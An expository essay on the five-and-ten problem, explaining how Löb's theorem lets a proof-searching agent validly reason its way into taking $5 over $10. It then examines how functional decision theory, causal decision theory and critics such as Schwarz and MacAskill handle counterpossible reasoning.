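# Functional decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

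## How a valid proof can make an agent take $5 instead of $10

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10, but if it is a computer program that can prove theorems about its own code, a logically valid argument can lead it to take the $5. Benja Fallenstein, Vladimir Slepnev and others worked this out in the early 2010s, partly on the web forum LessWrong and partly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

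The five-and-ten problem bears on functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017. An FDT agent picks whichever output of its decision function would give the best result, so it needs to know what would follow from outputs that its program never gives. The problem is a small, fully specified case in which a sensible-looking way of finding this out fails badly.

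### Why one of the options is impossible

Most work on rational choice treats the outcome as a function of the action, so the agent can evaluate the function for each action and choose the action with the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that this suits an agent that is outside its problem, like a person playing a video game. An agent that is part of the world has no such function available. Its choice is a fact about the world, and if it knows its own program well enough, it can deduce what it will choose.

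Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that returns 5. Then "this program returns 5" is a truth of arithmetic, and "this program returns 10" is false in the same way that 7 × 8 = 54 is false. But to compare the two bills, the agent has to ask what would happen if it returned 10. A statement about what would happen if something false were true is a counterfactual. When the "if" part is logically impossible, as it is here, the statement is a counterpossible (Demski and Garrabrant write "counterlogical"), and most accounts of counterfactuals don't help evaluate such statements.

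Probability theory does not help either. The usual way to evaluate an action is to compute the probability of each result given the action, P(result and action) / P(action). If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

The problem starts with how formal logic defines "if A then B". This statement, written A → B, is called the material conditional, and it is false only when A is true and B is false. So whenever A is false, A → B is true, whatever B is. For example, "If 7 × 8 = 54, then Paris is in Peru" is true. Likewise, if a program returns 5, every material conditional that begins "if this program returns 10" is true.

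### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem with two short programs, an agent A and a universe U. Each program can refer to its own source code and the other's through a technique called quining. The code below slightly changes the original notation.

```
A():
    go through all proofs up to some limit
    if one of them proves a sentence of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
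        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x > y:
            return 5
    otherwise return 10

U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if A() = 10, return 10
```

The agent receives whichever amount it picks. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds none. If the search runs long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though taking the $5 does not lead to more money.

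The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems that can express statements about programs and about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem is that if such a system proves □P → P, where □P means "P is provable in this system", then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □P → P also proves P. If P is false, the system has then proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths can therefore prove □P → P only when it can also prove P, even though □P → P expresses no more than trust in the system's own proofs. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explained that this theorem about arithmetic comes up so often in research on artificial agents because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part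 of the universe.

For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0),

where "A = 5" is short for "program A returns 5". Assume for now that the limit on the search is no obstacle.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. P has the form that the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0. So the search comes upon P, or upon some other sentence with x > y before it, and in either case the agent returns 5. Hence A = 5.
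3. The universe program returns 5 when the agent does. Hence U = 5, and the first half of P, A = 5 → U = 5, is true.
4. Because A = 5, the statement A = 10 is false. The second half of P, A = 10 → U = 0, is therefore true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 relied on nothing except the text of the two programs, and Peano arithmetic can carry out the same reasoning. It therefore proves □P → P.
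6. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
7. The search finds a proof of P, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking the $10 has a bad result, and the proof is correct only because the agent rejects the $10. They use the broader term "spurious counterfactual" to cover reasoners that don't use formal proofs. In a spurious counterfactual, the agent judges an action to be bad for a reason that holds only if it doesn't take that action.

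The agent's proof of A = 10 → U = 0 is consistent with A = 10 → U = 10, which anyone who reads the universe program can prove. Both are material conditionals, and together they imply only that A is not 10, since if A were 10 then U would have to be both 10 and 0. The agent takes $5, so A is not 10. The system has therefore proved nothing false, and the figure of $0 describes no situation that could arise.

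The first half of P always holds, and because A = 10 → U = 10, the second half holds only if A is not 10. In this problem, P is therefore equivalent to A = 5. The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* concludes that the agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if X is provable, then X" can also prove X, so the agent proves that it will take $5 and takes it.

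Giving the agent more time to search only makes it more likely to find this proof. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent with a person who knows she will take the $10 and wonders what it would be like if she took the $5. She may come up with something absurd ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this does her no harm because it is about the worse option. The agent's absurd prediction is about the better option, so it never takes the $10 and never finds out that the prediction was absurd.

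Two readers asked why the argument does not work equally well for the $10, in the discussion under *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant, the forum version of the same material. Let Q be the mirror image of P, the sentence that taking $10 yields $10 and taking $5 yields $0. If "Q is provable" implied A = 10, Löb's theorem would deliver the $10. One of the readers, Eigil Rischel, saw after an exchange with another commenter why this step fails. To return 5, the agent needs only to find a proof in favour of 5, but to return 10, it must fail to find one. A proof of Q guarantees that failure only if the system is consistent, so that it does not also prove the opposite. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the system can carry out the argument for the $5 but not the one for the $10.

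### Slepnev's example

Fallenstein was the first to notice that proofs of this sort threaten updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's theory that an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it has made any observations. Slepnev had been building versions of UDT that used proof search. Fallenstein later summarised these agents in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. For each action, they try to prove a sentence of the form "if I take this action, my utility is n", and then they take the action with the highest n. Fallenstein worried that such an agent might prove that taking the $5 gives a utility of 5 and taking the $10 gives a utility of 1, take the $5, and so make the second sentence vacuously true. Two other forum members asked for a worked case, and Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

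Slepnev's agent checks a proof it is given instead of searching for one. If the proof validly shows that some action is the best available, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem in its own way. Action 1 pays $5 and any other action pays $10. In a first draft, the agent received the proof directly as an input. This could not work, because the proof would have had to include statements about what the agent does on receiving that same proof, and a proof cannot contain a full copy of itself. Slepnev solved this by having a separate program, Q, generate the proof, so that the statements inside it can refer to Q's output by name instead of spelling it out.

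Q searches all possible proofs for a proof of the sentence X, "If the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it takes any other action, the utility is at most 5." If X is provable, Q will find a proof and give it to the agent, which will accept it and take action 1. X will then be true, because the utility is 5 and the claim about other actions holds vacuously when the agent takes none of them. So "if X is provable, then X" is provable, and by Löb's theorem X is provable too. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

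The example is disturbing because the agent checks everything and Q never gives it an invalid step. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent cannot rely on just any source of proofs, even one that guarantees their validity, since valid arguments can steer it to arbitrary actions. In the comments on cousin_it's post, Vladimir Nesov blamed the combination of Q skipping the natural proofs to accept only the spurious one and the agent acting on whatever Q produces. He remarked that such a prover "can argue you into doing anything at all". Demski and Garrabrant's version has no separate program like Q. The asymmetry is in the agent itself, which responds only to proofs in favour of 5.

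### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here, and consider a fairer agent. This agent looks for any proof of what the two actions lead to, stops at the first one it finds, and takes the action that comes out better in it. Its choice depends on the order of the search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10 in the simple universe above, because the proof that 5 yields 5 and 10 yields 10 is only a few lines long.

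The good result depends on the universe being simple, though. In a variation in Slepnev's post, the branch that pays 10 first runs a long and complicated computation. A proof that the better action pays 10 has to follow that computation to its end, which makes the proof longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it shows that the agent never enters the branch, so it doesn't need to follow the computation. With enough padding, the spurious proof becomes much shorter than the other, and the seemingly harmless design choice of searching first where proofs are likely to be short would lead the agent to find it. If the long branch pays 0 instead of 10, the agent may well choose correctly because of a spurious proof, so good behaviour in a test is not evidence of good reasoning.

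In the discussion under his post with Garrabrant, Demski explained why this mistake is easy to make. People who build theorem provers think of the proofs as a fixed set that the program searches, with the order affecting only its speed. They have no reason to expect the order to affect which theorems are true, but it does when the theorems are about the prover's own next action.

I think the published arguments against the fairer agent are weaker than those against the lopsided one.

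Löb's theorem needs "if P is provable, then P". This no longer follows from reading the code when the agent stops at the first proof of any kind, because it might find a proof in favour of 10 earlier, and then the existence of a proof of P would not make P true. Slepnev raised this difficulty in 2012, when a commenter asked whether one could rig a universe so that an agent of this fairer type was sure to meet a spurious proof first, and he did not know the answer. Another commenter, gRR, tried several constructions in the same thread, but none convinced him. It is a theorem that the lopsided agent takes the $5, while the case for the fairer agent doing so rests on an argument about the lengths of proofs, which makes the failure a real risk in complicated universes without showing that it must happen.

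### Is the agent simply built to fail?

Critics on the forums have based objections on that difference. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the derivation has a gap if the agent halts at the first proof it finds. If the agent instead ignores every proof except the one that favours 5, the post says, the derivation works, but the agent was "doomed" to take at most $5 and its behaviour is unsurprising. Ian Televan made a related complaint to Demski, that the program isn't written to maximise anything, so picking less than the maximum doesn't count as a failure.

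This is a fair description of the code. Demski and Garrabrant's agent does choose 5 when it finds a proof, though it can still return 10 if its search is too short. Demski replied to Televan that a design has to be judged by how well it performs, that this one looks reasonable to anyone unfamiliar with spurious proofs, and that somebody had once seriously proposed something like it.

Fallenstein's note, written around a MIRI workshop in December 2013, gives a better answer by showing why a careful engineer might want the lopsidedness. Realistic agents can seldom prove that an action is the best of all, so a more modest design has a built-in fallback action and departs from it only if it finds, within a time limit, a proof that a particular alternative yields more. If the fallback is the $10 and the alternative is the $5, this is essentially the agent above. The rule is meant as a safeguard,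 but given a long enough search, the agent can prove that the fallback pays nothing and so abandon it for any alternative that pays more than nothing.

Fallenstein also identified a kind of agent that avoids this problem. The agent wants only to get at least $7, and it takes an action once it has proved that the action achieves this. It never has to consider an action that it does not take. Acting makes the "if" part of the conditional it proved true, so the conditional cannot be vacuously true. The problem arises when an agent compares actions, because it then needs a value for the action it does not take.

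### Searches of limited length

Another objection is that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, whereas any program that halts can check only proofs up to some length. The shortest proof of P might be longer than that limit, in which case step 2 of the derivation fails.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, closed this gap. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". Critch counts characters and not lines, since a three-line proof is not short if its first line would fill a computer's memory. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Critch proved that

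if the system proves "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is some threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k.

To grow fast enough, the limit only has to outgrow the logarithm of k, with an allowance for how much longer a proof becomes when it is rewritten within the system as a fact about the system's own proofs. Critch expects that allowance to be roughly proportional to the length of the proof in practical theorem provers.

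To apply this to the five-and-ten problem, let the agent search all proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be the sentence P for that agent. Steps 1 to 4 work for every k, because they assume only a proof that the search can reach. One general argument covers all the agents, and adapting it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, whose number grows with the logarithm of k. A limit of a million characters, for example, takes seven digits to write. The search limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof the agent has to find, so beyond some threshold p(k) holds and the agent takes the $5.

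The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, and below the threshold the agent may well take the $10. This is little reassurance to a designer, because it means the program gets worse as its search gets longer. Critch published the result in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), a paper in a logic journal, and concluded in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness".

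Critch's main example has a better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program named FairBot reads its opponent's code, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself and k is large, both programs cooperate, by the same bounded theorem that costs the other agent $5. One would expect both to defect, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them either guessed wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

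## How functional decision theory arrives at the $10

The agent in the two-program version of the problem acts on whatever its proof search finds. An FDT agent instead compares the results of its possible outputs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents this comparison as one of three ways to complete a formula that FDT shares with its two main rivals.

### One formula, three hypotheticals

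The formula is for expected utility. Leaving out observations, which play no part in the five-and-ten problem, the value of an action a is

EU(a) = the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of P(a ↪ o) × U(o).

U(o) is how much the agent values the outcome o, measured here in dollars. P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o would occur in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The formula does not specify how to construct that case, and the three theories construct it differently.

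Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. P(a ↪ o) is the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a): the agent supposes she has learned that she does a, and updates her beliefs about everything that correlates with it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best causal effects. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version built on the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node is a variable, the arrows show what causes what, and each node has a rule for computing its value from the nodes that point to it. To evaluate an act a, the agent performs an operation written do(Act = a). She sets the act node to a, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, then follows the arrows out from it and recomputes each node she reaches, leaving all the others unchanged.

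FDT performs the same operation on a different node, which represents the output of the agent's decision function. That output is a mathematical fact rather than a physical act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

The change matters because other things may depend on the same function. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both displays depend on what the sum is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something different if it had shown something different. Mere correlation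 does not count, so if both calculators happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink had the Paris one been green.

Newcomb's problem shows what FDT gains from this. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A CDT agent holds the contents fixed, sees that the transparent box always adds $1,000, and takes both. An FDT agent considers each possible output of her function, and in her graph the prediction changes with the output. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box.

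### The "true" operator and the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator that they call "true". It takes a logical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to what they would be if that sentence were true, even if it is in fact false. With P for the agent's probabilities, V for the value of the outcome and E for an expected value, FDT would choose the action a that maximises

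E(V | true(FDT(P) = a)).

For every action except the one the function really outputs, this is a question about a counterpossible. The operator would therefore have to evaluate counterpossibles, which is exactly what the five-and-ten problem requires, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that "it's not clear how to define" such an operator. Conditional probability cannot replace it, because no known formal definition of conditional probability works for false logical sentences. Some supporters of FDT hope that someone will find one, which would give an evidential version of the theory.

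The paper's official version, equation (4), avoids the operator by giving the agent more to start with. CDT already needs a graph of what causes what. FDT can ask for a graph G that also covers logical, mathematical and computational dependence, and then reuse Pearl's operation:

FDT(P, G) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)).

"FDT(P, G)" on the left side of the equation is the action that the procedure produces, while on the right it names a node in the agent's own model that stands for the result of the calculation she is carrying out. Quining makes this self-reference possible, and it isn't viciously circular because the agent can have a node for the result without yet knowing what the result is.

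The agent must already have G before she applies the formula. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek defines a decision situation by the agent's credences, options and utilities, and observes that the causal-model version of FDT amounts to adding a graph to that definition.

### A $1 bill and a $100 bill

Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention the five-and-ten problem or Löb's theorem. They come closest in their criticism of EDT, where an agent has to choose between $1 and $100.

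Suppose an EDT agent is certain she will take the $1. Taking the $100 then has probability zero, so she cannot condition on it, and the paper's version of EDT leaves such actions out of the comparison. She therefore takes the $1, which makes her belief correct. The same 0/0 difficulty arises in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent's belief about what it will do also turns out to be correct.

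The standard defence is that an agent is never completely certain what she will do, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the Cosmic Ray Problem, in which the agent again chooses between $1 and $100. With some tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

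Suppose the agent believes, based on her model, that she almost always takes the $1. Then taking the $100 would mean a ray had struck her, so conditional on taking it she expects $100 − $1,000 = −$900. Conditional on taking the $1 she expects about $1, so she takes the $1, as her model predicted. An agent who starts out expecting to take the $100 is just as consistent, because for her taking the $1 would mean a ray had struck her and she would lose $999. Under EDT, the agent's prior expectation about her own choice therefore determines what she chooses.

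In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had already described a similar agent, which takes the best action only when cosmic rays hit it and would then pay a large sum to have itself reset. They concluded that undefined probabilities are not the main cause of the problem, because even a well-defined conditional probability can carry information about what might make the agent take an action, which is irrelevant to what the action would achieve.

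Let ε be the chance of a ray. This chance is the same whatever an FDT agent's function outputs, because no arrow in her graph runs from the function to the ray. If the function outputs "take the $100", she gets $100 with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε she takes the $1 instead and pays for the check-up, so she expects 100 − 1,099ε dollars. If it outputs "take the $1", she expects 1 − 901ε dollars. The first figure is higher whenever ε is below one half, so in that case she chooses the $100.

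The Cosmic Ray Problem is circular in the same way as a spurious proof, but there the bad reason for rejecting the better bill is a statistical correlation, which an FDT agent ignores because it is not a dependency. In the five-and-ten problem, the bad reason is a theorem about the agent's own program. An FDT agent is supposed to respect logical constraints, so she needs some way to tell which theorems describe what depends on her output and which do not.

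### Two runs of the five-and-ten problem

Take the natural graph first:

function output → act → money.

The act is whatever the function outputs. The money is $5 if the act is 5, and $10 if the act is 10.

To evaluate an output of 5, an FDT agent sets the first node to 5, which makes the act 5 and the money $5. She then sets the first node to 10, which makes the act 10 and the money $10. The second amount is larger, so she takes the $10.

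The agent's beliefs about herself do not affect this. Even if she began by assigning probability 1 to an output of 5, the operation would overwrite that value, and the rule for the money node has an entry for 10 whether or not she ever takes the $10. The Löbian argument does not apply to her either, because she consults only her graph and does not search for proofs.

The graph also prevents the mistake in an informal version of the problem, which the LessWrong page *5 and 10* describes. An agent reasons that she cares only about money, so if she took the $5, the $5 would have to be more money than the $10, and therefore she should take the $5. An FDT agent cannot reason this way, because changing a node in the graph affects only what is downstream of it. The amounts on the bills are not downstream of her choice, so when she imagines taking the $5, she imagines having the smaller bill.

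Suppose the arrows stay the same and an act of 5 still brings $5, but the rule for the money node now says that an act of 10 brings $0. The agent gets $5 if she sets the first node to 5 and $0 if she sets it to 10, so an agent following Equation (4) now takes the $5.

She then receives $5, as her graph predicted. However many times she faces the same choice, she will take the $5 and her prediction will be right. Only taking the $10 could show her that the graph's entry for the $10 is wrong, and she never takes it. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a general danger of spurious counterfactuals, which can remove the feedback that would have corrected them.

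The formula was the same in both runs, so the graph alone decided which bill the agent took.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that equation (4) works if the graph is accurate, and they test their agents only with accurate models, because an agent who believes she is playing checkers when the game is chess reveals little about her skill at making decisions. The second graph is surely a mistake of this kind, so they could exclude it for the same reason. But a checkers player at a chessboard will soon see a piece make a move that her model rules out, whereas the agent with the second graph never observes anything that conflicts with it.

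Logic does not expose the mistake either. With the second graph, the function outputs 5, so the $0 entry and the $10 entry are both true as material conditionals, as they were for the proof-searching agent. An agent that filled in its graph from theorems about its own program could therefore end up with either entry. To prefer the $10 entry, it would need to answer the original question of what would follow from an output that its function cannot give.

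A human reader hardly notices this step. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, but they defer that theory because it is clear what depends on what in their examples. The dependence is just as clear to anyone who looks at the two bills in the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a person is outside the problem and has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a gap where the agent goes, "which is most of the work".

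### Causal decision theory takes the $10 too

A CDT agent can leave out the node for the function and use the graph "act → money". She calculates that setting the act to 5 gives her $5 and setting it to 10 gives her $10, so she takes the $10.

This follows from a general result in the 2017 paper. EDT, CDT and FDT assign the same value to each action if, apart from the act's dependence on the decision function, every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from the act's causal effects. The five-and-ten problem with its natural graph meets this condition, so even an EDT agent takes the $10, as long as she gives both acts some probability. The theories can assign different values only when something else in the world is correlated with the agent's decision without being caused by the act. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott,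 Everitt and Belardinelli used an extended kind of causal model to distinguish these theories and build a taxonomy of others.

Unlike CDT, FDT counts copies and predictors of the agent among the things that depend on her decision, but the five-and-ten problem has neither. Demski and Garrabrant similarly describe the five-and-ten problem as being about cutting one "you-shaped piece" out of the world, and problems like Newcomb's as being about what to do when there are several such pieces. The forum post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* builds this distinction into a revised theory. Its agent starts from the CDT action and departs from it only on finding a process in the world that matches its own decision process and that it can exploit. The five-and-ten problem contains no such process, so the agent takes the $10 on causal grounds.

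FDT therefore takes the $10 because of the part it shares with CDT, an operation on a graph that someone has already drawn correctly. If the graph had the $0 entry, a CDT agent would take the $5, as an FDT agent would. CDT also has its own difficulty getting a graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors and no single node called "the act". If the designer adds one anyway, the graph may omit important facts, such as that some choices take more computation than others and could overheat the machine.

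The two theories differ in how an agent could discover that an entry is wrong. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. To check what follows from picking up the $10, an experimenter can toss a coin to decide which bill somebody picks up, and then count the money. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for subjunctive dependence in general, and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The coin toss would not work here because it changes which bill a person picks up without changing the decision function. The function always gives the same output for the same input, so an experimenter cannot make it give the other output and see what happens.

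## Whether leaving the counterpossible undefined counts against the theory

FDT requires an agent to imagine outputs that her decision function never gives. The five-and-ten problem asks how to do that, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave the question open. In Newcomb's problem, FDT at least has the agent treat the prediction as varying with her choice. The five-and-ten problem has no predictor, so once the hypothetical is supplied, the agent only has to compare 5 with 10.

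A critic who makes this complaint may mean that FDT is incomplete and that more research could supply the missing part. She may mean that it is circular, because the missing part is the answer the agent wanted. Or she may mean that no research could supply the part, because there is no fact about what would happen if a function had a different value.

### What the theory leaves out

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he objected that they never explain how to compute the probability of an outcome on the supposition that a function has an output it doesn't have. He also knew of no good model for supposing impossible things.

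Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they argue by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In such an argument, they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent that returns 5 and reasons this way would conclude that taking the $10 would bring $10, that it would bring $0, and that it would bring any other amount.

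Schwarz also doubted that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. While the agent supposes that her function returns 10, she presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. If the function actually returns 5, those axioms imply that it does not return 10. She would then be certain of the axioms and certain that something they imply is false, which the laws of probability forbid. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers FDT, and that theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent when an agent supposes something. The theorem derives the maximising of expected utility from more basic conditions.

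His last worry was about how much else the agent should suppose is different when she supposes that her decision function gives a different answer to one problem. The same function handles many problems. If she also supposes that it answers the others differently, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change, and that people answer these fairly well.

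The comparison with mathematicians fails in the five-and-ten problem because somebody who explores the consequences of an unsettled conjecture doesn't know whether she is supposing something impossible, whereas the agent can prove that what it is supposing is impossible. The paper has a better example, that if Fermat's last theorem were false, elliptic curves would have different properties. Mathematicians find this informative even though they know the theorem is true. But they support the claim with a proof, and the agent has an equally valid proof that taking the $10 would bring $0. Keeping the question narrow doesn't help either. "What would I get if I took the $10?" is about as narrow as a question can be, and the proof-searching agent gets it wrong.

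William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, endorsed the worry about coherence. He argued that without an account of these hypotheticals, nobody can tell what FDT recommends even in the examples meant to motivate it, which makes it a "promissory note" and not yet a decision theory. Abram Demski replied in the discussion under the critique that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, largely answers the worry because it doesn't require certainty about everything that known facts imply. But he said the method had not yet provided the hypotheticals FDT needs, only a kind of conditional probability closer in spirit to EDT.

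### Are all counterpossibles true?

The standard theory of counterfactuals comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. To evaluate "if A were true, C would be true", one takes the possible worlds where A is true that are most like the actual world, and checks whether C is true in them. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds. Lewis then counts the counterfactual as true, because there is no world where A is true and C is false. Stalnaker gets the same result by adding an absurd world where everything is true.

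On this view every counterpossible is trivially true. For a program that returns 5, "if I took the $10 I would get $0" is true, and so is "if I took the $10 I would get $10". The agent has no reason to prefer either figure, so it is no better off than with the material conditional.

Defenders of the view, such as Timothy Williamson, value its simple logic and its fit with proofs by contradiction. Opponents point to counterpossibles that look plainly false. Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. Daniel Nolan observed that if Hobbes had secretly managed it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems wrong to say that they would have. Yudkowsky and Soares refer their readers to six works on counterpossibles, including *Why Counterpossibles Are Non-Trivial*, but do not adopt any particular account.

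The main non-trivial account adds impossible worlds, in which contradictions or mathematical falsehoods can be true without everything else being true. A counterpossible is true if its second part holds in the nearest worlds where its first part does, and some counterpossibles are false. To use this account, the agent needs a reason to count one impossible world as nearer than another.

Suppose an agent returns 5. In one impossible world it returns 10 and gets $10, and in another it returns 10 and gets $0. Counting broken theorems does not settle which world is nearer, though the $10 world may look obviously nearer because the $0 world also breaks the rule that the universe pays whatever the agent picks. A = 10 → U = 10 and A = 10 → U = 0 are both theorems, and each world violates one of them.

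A = 10 → U = 10 can be proved from the universe program alone, while proving A = 10 → U = 0 also requires the agent's program. One could therefore say that the nearest worlds are those that preserve whatever can be proved without looking at the agent's code. This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, but it would break FDT's treatment of predictors. Suppose a predictor runs a differently written program that computes the same function as the agent's. Proving that the two outputs match requires looking at the agent's code, so the rule would discard the match, and an FDT agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

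The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates the trouble with nearness using a sum from Yudkowsky and Soares. The sum 6288 + 1048 might fail to equal 7336 in many ways. Addition might have an exception for this one pair of numbers, the plus sign might mean subtraction, or the numeral 1048 might name some other number. Each would change different things. Likewise, a function that returned 10 instead of 5 might have an exception for this one choice, or it might work on quite different principles. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* takes the view that building a formal model of impossible statements isn't very hard, and that the real problem is working out what depends on what.

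MacAskill tries to picture the nearest world in which that sum is different, but he doesn't find one an agent could use. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and therefore without anything of value, which would mean there is no $10 bill to take.

### Does causal decision theory have the same gap?

Demski conceded to MacAskill that the difficulty of specifying these hypotheticals would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he did not think any could. He argued that CDT also starts from a description of what causes what, so it relies as much as FDT does on something still to be worked out. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison when they take their graph as given.

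This is a good answer to the general charge of circularity. A decision theory turns beliefs about consequences into a choice, so it needs those beliefs as input, and using a graph obtained by other means is not circular. Offering FDT as a solution to the five-and-ten problem would be circular, because the graph's entry for the $10 is the only thing in question there, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as one.

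The answer is weaker if the graph is supposed to be FDT's main contribution. A correspondent quoted in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggested that people go wrong in formalising problems with good predictors, not in their decision theories. FDT would then be a way of formalising such problems so that standard methods give the right answer. On this reading, if FDT doesn't explain how to draw the graph, it leaves out its most important part.

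Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that, without a counterpart to Pearl's method of inferring causal graphs, their formula "rests on shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's. They do not know whether anyone can find such a counterpart within Pearl's framework.

Demski was not sure that CDT has the easier task. He imagined a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to infer that it controls both players than to work out that they run on separate computers and are causally independent. Ordinary methods of finding causes might therefore find the links that FDT requires, though Demski admitted that this would be an unprincipled accident. The example helps FDT with copies, but not with the five-and-ten problem, because a robot that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects can observe the outcomes that accompany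 each action, while an agent that always takes the $5 has no data about taking the $10.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that CDT agents imagine impossible things too. A deterministic agent can take only one action. They say that imagining that she takes another while her decision function stays the same is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, even though the sum is still 7336.

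Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. He says that when we consider what would happen if someone took one box, we consider a scenario in which her decision function tells her to take one box. He adds that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't need impossible propositions, and that Pearl's probably doesn't either. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), arguing that CDT does not hold fixed the initial conditions that led to the act, so using it never requires imagining that those conditions determine one act while the agent does another.

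Demski at first argued for the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that physics is mathematics, so a question about what would have happened physically is really a question about what would have been true mathematically. Another commenter objected that one can take the equations of a physical system, change its state at one moment, and calculate what happens next. The change violates a physical law at that moment, but the question of what happens next still has a definite answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

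The commenter's method also works on the two programs in the five-and-ten problem. If we pause the universe program after it has called the agent and received a 5, replace the 5 with a 10, and let the program continue, it returns 10. This doesn't require supposing that the agent's program returns 10 as a matter of arithmetic. CDT therefore has a well-defined hypothetical here, as long as we know where the agent's choice enters the universe program.

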